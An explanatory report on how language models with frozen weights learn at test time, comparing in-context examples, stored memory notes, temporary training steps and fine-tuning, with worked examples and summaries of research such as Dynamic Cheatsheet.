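# Test-time learning in large language models without weight updates, compared with test-time scaling and fine-tuning

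## What does it mean for a language model with fixed weights to learn?

In test-time learning, a language model does better on later inputs because of earlier ones, during ordinary use and without any change to its weights. For example, an assistant might misread a customer's file format on Monday, be corrected, and read it correctly on Tuesday. The term "test-time learning" can sound like a contradiction to people who build these systems, because in most of machine learning, "learning" means changing the weights.

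A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. What it predicts depends on its weights, or parameters: billions of numbers that fix how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. These numbers start out random, and training sets them. The training program runs the network on some text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the true next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such gradient step, in symbols, is

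θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then do more of it with examples and human feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning resumes the same procedure on a finished model, with a chosen dataset.

Test time, or inference, is the period when people use the trained model. The weights usually stay fixed during this period, while the context changes from one request to the next. The context is the text the model can read as it produces its next token, including instructions, documents, the user's question and the model's answer so far. The context window limits the length of this text. Assistants that seem to remember their users also do so without changing the weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer,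 the software around the model keeps facts about the user in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a model before release. Training on new material tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see in large ones. A model that took a training step on every piece of user feedback would also be easy to corrupt, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests run before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps changing afterwards. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, add that most customers reach a model through an interface that only exchanges text, so they cannot change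 its weights. But a frozen model has no memory of its own. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes deployed models that start each problem afresh, often working out the same insights again and repeating the same errors.

### A definition that leaves the weights out

A language model with fixed weights can still learn, if learning means doing better on later inputs because of earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that handle a long series of related problems, distinguishes stateless systems from stateful ones. Inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on arrive in order, and a rule π turns the information available to the system into an answer. A stateless system answers each input from that input alone, giving π(xₜ), so it cannot improve over the series, however capable it is. A stateful system gives π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁),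 where the history Hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier inputs and the score that each answer received.

Scores may rise towards the end of a series of problems only because the later ones are easier, and a strong model may score well throughout without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the same system twice on the same problem, once with its history and once without, and call the difference in score the gain. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026), which compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weights, uses the same baseline.

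The notation π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁) does not specify where the history is stored. It can be in the context, in a store outside the model or in the weights, and *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring field, identifies the same three places. They differ mainly in the resources they require and how long they preserve the history. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. An external store is easy to write to and read through, but it only helps if retrieval returns the right entry when it is needed. The context is the fastest of the three but the most volatile, because the window has a hard limit and very long contexts dilute the model's attention.

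### One misread invoice

Suppose an accounts office uses a model to read invoices from a firm that writes dates day-first, so that 03/04 means 3 April. The model's training text contained both day-first and month-first dates, and the model reads 03/04 as 4 March four times in five.

The office could draw twenty answers and take the most common. At those odds, 3 April wins an outright majority less than once in a thousand tries, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. Extra computation can still help if the invoice itself contains a clue. If the same page gives a due date of 17/04, the day must come first, since there is no seventeenth month, and a longer chain of reasoning may use this to settle on 3 April. Both methods are test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a question. But the model still reads the date on the next invoice as 4 March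 if there is no such clue. Hou and colleagues distinguish test-time scaling from learning because sampling and search can improve one answer but usually leave the system unchanged afterwards.

Or the office could put a worked example into the prompt, say an earlier invoice dated 25/03 together with the correct reading, 25 March. The model now has evidence of the firm's convention and reads 03/04 as 3 April. This is in-context learning, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in the 2020 paper on the model GPT-3. *Nested Learning* (2025) summarises their definition as using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task solely from the context. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) writes it as

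y ~ P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

which reads: the answer y comes from the model's probability distribution P, given K worked examples and the new input x. Here K is 1. The function P is the same before and after, since the weights are the same, and only the material to the right of the bar has changed. Every later invoice in that conversation benefits. When someone closes the conversation, the next one starts from 4 March.

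A correction can outlast the conversation if the software saves it as a note, such as "This firm writes dates day-first; 03/04 is 3 April", and adds it to the context whenever an invoice from that firm arrives. Hou and colleagues would classify this as memory. They also count skills, such as a short program that parses the firm's dates, and protocols, such as a standing instruction about European suppliers. All of these remain after the conversation ends, and colleagues whose software reads the same store benefit too. But storage also introduces new errors, because the search may miss the note or apply it to an American supplier. The note itself may also be wrong, since in some systems, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model decides what was correct and worth keeping. A stored line reading "this firm writes month-first" would then lead the model to repeat the original mistake on every invoice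 from that firm.

Test-time training changes the weights, usually temporarily. The software computes the loss on the corrected 25/03 invoice, takes one or a few gradient steps, reads the new invoice with the updated model and then discards the change. Often the steps update only a LoRA, a small trainable add-on that leaves the original weights intact. This might raise the chance of "3 April" from one in five to two in three. The result depends heavily on the training signal. Without a corrected example, the software might train on the raw text of the firm's other invoices, where dates like 25/03 show that the day comes first. Or it might reward the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, as TTRL does. On this invoice the majority is wrong, so that reward would make 4 March even more likely.

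With fine-tuning, finally, the developer would collect several hundred labelled invoices, train on them, test the result and release a new version. That version would read dates day-first for every user without a reminder. If all the invoices came from this one firm, it may also misread American invoices, since nothing in the data showed where the convention stops. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of updating a model, describes full fine-tuning as often too expensive for frequent updates. A LoRA is much cheaper, and Transformer likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is good for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

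| Remedy | What changes | What signal drives it | How long it lasts | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty sampled answers | Nothing beyond the answer itself | Agreement among the answers, or a checker | This invoice | Whoever reads this answer |
| Worked example in the prompt | The context | The example | Until the conversation closes or the example drops out of the window | That conversation |
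| Stored note | An external store, and through it the context | A correction, or the model's own judgement | Until someone edits or deletes it | Every user and model with access to the store |
| Temporary training step | Some weights, often a LoRA | A loss on a corrected example, on raw text or on the model's own majority answer | Until the reset, after one input or a whole stream | Requests that run on the altered copy |
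| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a lasting add-on | A loss on a chosen dataset | Until a later version replaces it | Everyone who uses that version |

The worked example and the note are more alike than the table suggests. In both cases the model reads some text and answers accordingly, and the difference is who supplies the text the next time. *Panini* (2026), a paper on structured memory for language models, similarly treats in-context learning as a form of continual learning without parameter changes, but adds that the standard form leaves open how information is selected, stored and accumulated over time. A note-keeping system is one way to do this.

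### One name for two things

The literature uses "test-time learning" inconsistently. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a method that updates a LoRA on unlabelled test data, which this report calls test-time training. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) use it for a frozen model with a stored memory. Zheng and colleagues (2026), who include Jinwu Hu, describe "training-free test-time learning", in which the model stays frozen and the system adapts by adding to a store of written rules. Only the qualifier "training-free" distinguishes this use from Hu's earlier one. From here on, "test-time learning" means learning with frozen weights.

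*CL-bench* (2026) distinguishes "context learning", in which a model acquires new knowledge from a supplied text, from "in-context learning", in which examples show it the pattern of a task. *CL-bench* is a different benchmark from Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues abbreviate to CL-BENCH.

An older pair of terms, in-weights learning and in-context learning, is cleaner, but it has no room for drawing more answers. Arjmandi (2026), in *Sensi*, a paper about an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games, offers a three-way division that does:

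- Test-time compute spends more computation on an answer, for instance through longer reasoning or a vote among samples, with the parameters frozen.
- Test-time training makes gradient updates to the parameters on the test input.
- Test-time in-context learning keeps the parameters frozen while knowledge accumulates in an external database, from which the software fills the context at each turn.

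These correspond to the twenty answers, the temporary step and the stored note. The single worked example belongs with the note, although Arjmandi distinguishes Sensi from standard in-context learning because Sensi's knowledge outlasts any one context window.

Sensi's results show why a definition of learning should require better performance as well as a changed state. The first version solved two game levels. The second worked through an ordered list of things to learn, and a separate model call judged when it had learned them. It finished the list in about 32 actions but solved no levels. It had misdescribed changes on the screen and built a consistent but false account of the game from those errors, and the judge scored that account highly. Its database had accumulated plenty of content, but very little of that was learning by the behavioural definition.

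### Whether it deserves the word

Some writers would not use the word "learning" for frozen models at all. According to Transformer, learning at its core happens when a model updates its weights, and a model that can only consult its notes cannot really learn from its mistakes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the word similarly. It finds that prompt-based methods fall short in most settings and concludes that these settings require "actual learning", meaning changes to the weights.

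*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) makes the most careful case for this doubt. It argues that an ordinary learner encodes the examples it observes in its own knowledge, for instance by updating weights, whereas a language model combines the examples in its prompt with what its frozen weights already contain and encodes nothing. On this view, knowing something is not always the same as learning it. The invoice fits this description rather well, because the model already knew both date conventions and the 25/03 example only showed which to apply. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a related result. If the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with unchanged weights can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples, but in that setting it does more to identify the task than to learn it.

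De Wynter nonetheless grants that in-context learning satisfies a formal definition of learning, from Leslie Valiant's 1984 "probably approximately correct" framework. Under this definition, a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error stays below a set bound on new cases, including cases drawn from a different distribution than the examples. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner does this, so learning from a prompt can qualify. To see whether models meet the standard in practice, De Wynter tested four of them (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks, mostly over artificial symbols so that prior knowledge would help little. In one task, the model had to decide whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and some test sets differed increasingly from those examples. Each model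 made 1.89 million predictions.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the formal sense, but that experiments show it to be a weak form. Accuracy rose with more examples in the prompt and peaked at 50 to 100. The best average was 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string, where deliberate labelling errors capped the possible score at 95%, but it was 63% on checking a route through a maze and 16% on adding up a vending machine's balance. Accuracy also fell as the test cases moved away from the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

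That verdict is probably weaker evidence about whether the word "learning" applies than it seems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, each answered in a single call, and de Wynter expects reasoning models to do better. De Wynter's comparison programs, including decision trees and a small neural network, learned from data in the ordinary way, and on every task except the even-zeros one they also got worse when the test cases shifted. If failing under a shift means that a system hasn't learned, these programs hadn't learned either. A small side experiment does support the claim that in-context learning relies on prior training, since a model with random weights scored zero however many examples its prompt contained.

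The behavioural answer defines learning as the ability to behave in a given way based on experience, a definition that de Wynter quotes from the education literature, where it is widely accepted. Where the change occurs does not matter. The model reads 03/04 as 4 March without the earlier invoice and as 3 April with it, so by this definition it has learned. Some psychological theories also require the learner to encode knowledge and retrieve it over arbitrary periods. An example in a prompt does not meet this requirement, but a stored note does if the learner is the model together with its store, which is the unit that Asawa and colleagues evaluate.

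The weights criterion also counts temporary updates as learning. One of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* updates the weights for each input and resets them before the next. By this criterion the model learns something from every invoice, yet nothing carries over to the next one, although the updates could help with later pages of a single long document. A defender of the criterion can fairly answer that the model learned and then forgot. But the note would be more useful to the office with the misread dates, because it remains available for later invoices.

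The remaining objection is empirical. Text in a prompt may not carry over to new tasks as well as changed weights do, and some evidence supports this. In the same comparison, run on the small open model Qwen3-8B, methods that only rewrote the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but performed worse when the next one began.

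## How does a model pick up a new task from examples in its prompt?

The corrected 25/03 invoice changes how the model reads 03/04 without changing any weights. It does so through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens into the processing of later ones. Most language models are transformers, networks that stack dozens of attention layers. A single attention step is a few lines of well-understood arithmetic, but it is much less clear how a stack of layers works out a task from examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still calls the mechanism an open question.

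### Attention and induction heads

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer revises. Each layer contains many attention heads, which run side by side. A head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents. To update the current token, the head compares its query q with the key kᵢ of each token up to that point and averages the values vᵢ accordingly:

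output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The formula for aᵢ, called the softmax, turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the closest match. The weights fix how a head computes queries, keys and values, but the keys and values themselves come from the text, so the same frozen head can match and copy things that never appeared in training.

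The simplest way for a model to use its prompt is to complete a pattern that has already occurred there. If a story introduces "Zorvan Pelt" and "Zorvan" comes up again, "Pelt" is a good guess for the next word. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe how two attention heads in different layers make this prediction. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Pelt" contains a trace of "Zorvan". When "Zorvan" appears again, the later head's query matches that trace, so the head attends to "Pelt" and raises its probability as the next word. This later head, called the induction head, completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are.

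Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured learning from context by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Design changes that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when the gap grew. Switching these heads off in small models removed much of this learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same test to pretrained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, and the largest did far worse than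 before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Literal copying does not work on a new invoice, because 03/04 does not appear in the example. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models use a looser form of copying, in which the earlier A only has to resemble the current one. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found something close to this in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts listed up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ended with an unlabelled sentence. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. That label then works like an entry in a lookup table, with the class as its key and "foo" or "bar" as its value. At the new sentence,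 about ninety heads in the upper layers copy the labels whose keys match its class. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely, and without them the model leans towards repeating it.

Gao and Gao ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied internal activations from one run into the other. Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout reversed the answer, and in Qwen3-4B the attention values at the label tokens in nine upper layers accounted for 86% of the reversal. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the effect came through the attention keys instead. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class barely changed the answer, so the circuit passes on an example's class and label but almost nothing about its wording. This is among the most complete accounts of how pretrained models pick up a task from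 a prompt, but the task is narrow, with two classes and no instructions or long answers.

### Inferring which task the prompt shows

A circuit shows how the information moves, but it leaves open why training on next-word prediction should make a model good at learning from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that predicting ordinary documents already requires a similar skill. Each document has a hidden "concept". A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that works out early on that it is reading a biography predicts the rest better. The same inference helps with a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and Marie Curie was, to which GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". In this account, the model's prediction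 is an average over possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. The examples shift probability towards the concept that fits them, and the weights stay as they are. In the invoice case, suppose the model starts with 20% on "day first" and 80% on "month first", and that a date like 25/03 is a hundred times likelier in a day-first document (typing errors keep it from being impossible in the other kind). By Bayes' rule, the probability of "day first" after that one example is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 96%. Most examples are less decisive, but the evidence multiplies, so the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

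Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model's prediction becomes optimal, even though prompts don't resemble ordinary documents (in a biography, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi"). They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from prompts, did better with more and longer examples, and depended on the hidden structure. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process generates each document, that the model fits its training data exactly, and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts behind that data. The last assumption matters most here because, under it, a prompt selects a task that the model already has. The theorem of Wies and colleagues also treats the prompt as selecting an existing task.

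### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

Other researchers think the model does something closer to fitting its examples. They claim that a learning algorithm can run inside the forward pass, the computation that turns a network's input into its output. The clearest case is fitting a line through the origin, y = wx.

Suppose the prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y at x = 3. An ordinary learner could start from w = 0 and take one gradient step on the summed half-squared error:

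L(w) = ½(1w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

At w = 0 the loss is 2 + 8 = 10, and the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is

w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

and the prediction at x = 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. One step is enough only because 0.2 happens to be the ideal size for these points, namely 1/(1² + 2²). A step size of 0.1 would have given w = 1 and a prediction of 3, with more steps to go.

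A linear attention head is an attention head without the softmax. Suppose its query is the new x, each key is an example's x, each value is that example's y, and the head multiplies the total by 0.2.

| Example | Query × key | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

The products add up to 30, and 0.2 × 30 = 6. The two methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a stored weight of 2, then multiplies it by 3. The attention head multiplies each example by 3 directly and never stores a weight. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same head gives 0.2 × (3×3 + 6×6) = 9, as the rule y = 3x requires. The head's frozen weights specify only which number serves as key, which serves as value, and the factor 0.2. Without the examples in its context, the head outputs 0, whereas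 the gradient learner still has w = 2 and can answer.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general result, that one linear attention layer can reproduce one gradient step. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, set out the version that starts from a weight of zero, as above. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, which is different from showing that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained single linear attention layers on a stream of random regression tasks. The trained layers performed exactly as well as one gradient step, and their weights matched the construction.

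Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, ran similar experiments with standard transformers and found that the best-matching algorithm changes with the number of layers. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit. A small probe network could recover intermediate results from the deeper models' activations. The sum of each x times its y (10 in the example above) became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weight around layer 12. So a deep network may well compute the weight after all, but only as a temporary activation. With noise added to the examples, the predictions matched the best Bayesian estimate, so the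 Bayesian and algorithmic accounts agree at least in this setting.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt as if it had edited the weights. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into a small ordinary network whose first step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Suppose that attention would produce a vector a without the examples and a + δ with them. The next step then gives W(a + δ). The network would give the same result without the examples if W changed by

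ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly Wδ. A matrix of this form has rank 1, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row, the simplest change a matrix can undergo. With single numbers in place of vectors, let W be 5 and let the examples raise attention's output from 2 to 3. Then 5 × 3 = 15, and 7.5 × 2 = 15 too, so the examples act like an addition of 2.5 to the weight.

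The hardware never computes or stores this change, which also differs from token to token. For example, if attention's output at the next token rises from 4 to 4.5, the equivalent addition is 0.625. In general, therefore, no single edit to the weights could replace the prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues show that for linear attention with suitable weights, the implicit change equals one gradient step. For the two points above, that step is the move from 0 to 2.

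In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the examples and with the equivalent weight edits agreed to within about a millionth. Dherin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same examples, and the real and implicit updates reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, because the equivalence between examples and edits holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. It holds even for de Wynter's random-weight model, which scored zero with any number of examples, so it cannot be what makes a trained model learn.

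### Do real models work this way?

The two-point example works partly because it leaves out the softmax. A softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 5% and 95%, and the head would return roughly 3.9, a weighted average of the values 2 and 4. Such an average cannot exceed 4, so a real model would need further layers to reach 6.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) lists more such gaps. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the proofs require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA-7B's real matrices are far less sparse. The proofs also build the number of examples into the weights, so repeating both points makes the head above answer 12, although the line has not changed. And the models in the experiments were trained only on regression, while language models train on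 ordinary text.

A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied, and by a different amount than under gradient descent or two common variants. This rules out the strict equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent that some earlier papers had claimed, though the two could still be loosely similar.

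Naim and colleagues found that even models trained only on regression, which supply the best evidence for the algorithmic account, become inaccurate outside their training range. They trained 12-layer transformers on lines and curves with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on larger coefficients. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 within the training range, 0.62 when coefficients ranged up to 3, and 27 when they ranged up to 10. Least squares was exact in every case because the examples fully determine the line. Training on coefficients up to 10 made the models much more robust but less accurate in the original range. A network that had learned least squares as a general procedure would not fail like this. It seems more likely that these models learn a good approximation for the kind of data they were trained on. The models were small, so it is unclear how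 far the result applies to large language models.

### Misleading labels

In earlier work, giving the examples random labels barely hurt accuracy, which suggests that examples partly serve to show the format and the range of possible answers. But *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that giving every example the same label cut accuracy to 12% or less in six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) on four tasks. When the labels were nonsense words from a small set, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on that set and less than 0.2% on "dog", a word outside it.

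Liu takes this result as evidence against the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, arguing that a model inferring a sensible concept would not give up sensible answers. The result fits Gao and Gao's lookup table well, since a table containing only "foo" can only return "foo". But the case against the Bayesian account is weaker than it looks, because "always answer foo" fits every example perfectly, and a Bayesian learner should treat it as a plausible task.

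Consistently flipped labels, such as "negative" for every positive review, are a harder test because the model has to override what the words mean. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models fail this test, following the flipped labels about half the time (51.6% and 52.6% on two sets of film reviews), which is close to guessing between two labels. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this figure is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. In contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all of its models learned the flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a text, including two models with about 1.2 billion parameters that rely wholly or partly on a mechanism other than attention. Size alone therefore does not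 determine whether a model can learn flipped labels, and the choice of task and model probably matters a good deal.

### More examples, and their order

Context windows can now hold hundreds or thousands of examples, and using that many is called many-shot prompting. *AdapShot* (2026) varied the number from 0 to 1,024 and found that more examples did not consistently help, although they nearly always should if models ran a standard learning algorithm. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then declined. Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 50% and 60% on a grammar test regardless of the number of examples.

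Extra examples seem least useful where pretraining has already covered the task. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, with either 8 worked examples or all that were available. On competition mathematics (MATH500), accuracy fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400, and more answers were in the wrong format. On school word problems, accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 95.1%. The paper concludes that many-shot prompting is better suited to specialised tasks, which is a sensible reading of these results.

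The order of examples still matters in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025), whose tests included GPT-5-nano, compared reshuffling the same examples with choosing different ones. Scores had an average standard deviation of 0.0197 when the order changed and 0.0225 when the examples changed, so order affected scores nearly as much as selection did. The gap was small for classification and larger for open-ended generation. Larger models' scores varied somewhat less, although GPT-5-nano was unusually sensitive to order.

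For simple tasks, a long list of examples averages out the effects of their order. But *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders of the same examples on models with 14 billion parameters and found that, for reasoning tasks with worked solutions, results varied more between orders as the list got longer. The paper suggests that each worked solution changes the state from which the model reads the next one.

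### How far beyond pretraining

In the "foo" and "bar" prompts, the link between "foo" and pleasantness is new, but the model could already tell a pleasant sentence from an unpleasant one. Much of what models learn from prompts is probably also a new pairing of things they learned to distinguish in training.

A capable model with frozen weights can learn a rule from its prompt that contradicts its training. *MatheMagic* (2025) alters the rules of arithmetic and asks models to work out the change from up to 512 examples. With no examples, models scored about 20%, the share of questions that ordinary arithmetic still answers correctly. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned nothing. The Bayesian account can explain the GPT-5 models' learning only if its family of concepts is broad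 enough to include altered arithmetic. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test.

Adding examples can stop helping before the prompt is full. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow formal rules, using up to 1,536 examples (about 77,000 tokens). Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B can read 128,000 tokens, but they stopped improving well before 1,536 examples, and their loss later rose.

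Examples are also an indirect way to convey a rule that someone can state. In *MatheMagic*, Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% when the prompt explained the altered arithmetic without giving examples, while scores were more than 30 points lower when the rule had to be inferred from 512 examples. But in *CL-bench*, where models must learn from a supplied text, every model did worse as the text grew. Even GPT-5.1, which held up best, solved only 16.2% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of context. Newer models probably do better, but Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that context alone will not be enough, because a frozen model cannot follow fundamental shifts in its data. They propose using context for fast adaptation and updating the weights infrequently.

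## How does a frozen model carry lessons from one task to the next?

Unlike a worked example, a stored note can keep helping the model after the conversation ends. In most systems that write their own notes, the model attempts a task, another model call turns the attempt into a note, and the next attempt starts with that note in the context. The systems differ mainly in how they check new notes and what they do with old ones.

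### Answer, then rewrite the notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet is one of the simplest versions. Suzgun and colleagues built it from two calls to the same language model with different instructions. If xᵢ is the i-th problem and Mᵢ is the memory, a text that starts out empty, the two calls are

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

The generator, Gen, takes the problem and the memory and produces an answer ỹᵢ. The curator, Cur, takes the old memory, the problem and the answer, and rewrites the whole memory. Its instructions are to keep strategies and code that could help with other problems, correct or drop entries that look wrong, and keep the text short. The curator has no access to correct answers, so it must judge whether ỹᵢ was right, and that judgement affects what the model reads on the next problem.

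This version has two weaknesses. The memory learns from a problem only after the model has answered it, and past solutions disappear unless the curator copies them. A variant therefore keeps every past problem along with the model's answer to it. When a new problem arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar past cases, Rᵢ, and the curator revises the memory before the model answers:

Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)

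ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

The software measures similarity by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The model wrote the retrieved answers itself, so some of them are wrong.

Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on puzzles, competition mathematics and science questions. The generator's long prompt asks the model to plan, check its steps and, where useful, write Python code that the software then runs. To separate the effect of these instructions from that of the memory, one control used the same prompt with "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of the memory. Another control pasted the three similar past cases into the prompt without a curator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the retrieving variant in the last column.

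| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Empty memory | Past cases only | Curated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation balancing | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
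| MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 51.2 |

### Where the gain came from

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression worth 24, such as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) for 7, 7, 8 and 11. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. The curator stored the program, and the model reran it for each later puzzle. The gain over the empty memory was 80 points. Past cases alone gave 6%, while the version without retrieval reached 93%, so the curator's rewriting mattered far more than access to old answers.

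GPT-4o had written this program without help, and the stored note made it use the program every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its memory never contained a program worth reusing, and its score rose from 12% to 14%. A memory of this kind can only help a model reuse a good method it has already found at least once.

On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, most of Claude's improvement came from the longer prompt. Of the 133 questions in the 2020–24 set, Claude answered 9 correctly with the plain prompt, 40 with the longer prompt and an empty memory, and 54 with the memory in use. So 31 of the 45 additional correct answers came from the prompt and 14 from earlier questions. Pasting in similar past cases, without a curator, accounts for 12 of those 14. For GPT-4o, the memory added only one correct answer, 33 against 32. Equation balancing shows the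 same pattern, since the longer prompt alone took GPT-4o from 50% to 88%.

The paper's abstract highlights that Claude's accuracy on AIME more than doubled. That is true of AIME 2024, where it rose from 7 to 15 of 30 questions, but the empty-memory control got 11. Suzgun and colleagues did not repeat most of their runs, so the four-question difference could easily be luck. The result on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, is probably better evidence that notes help with varied problems, because the long prompt made almost no difference and the memory added 8.6 points for Claude, though it added nothing for GPT-4o.

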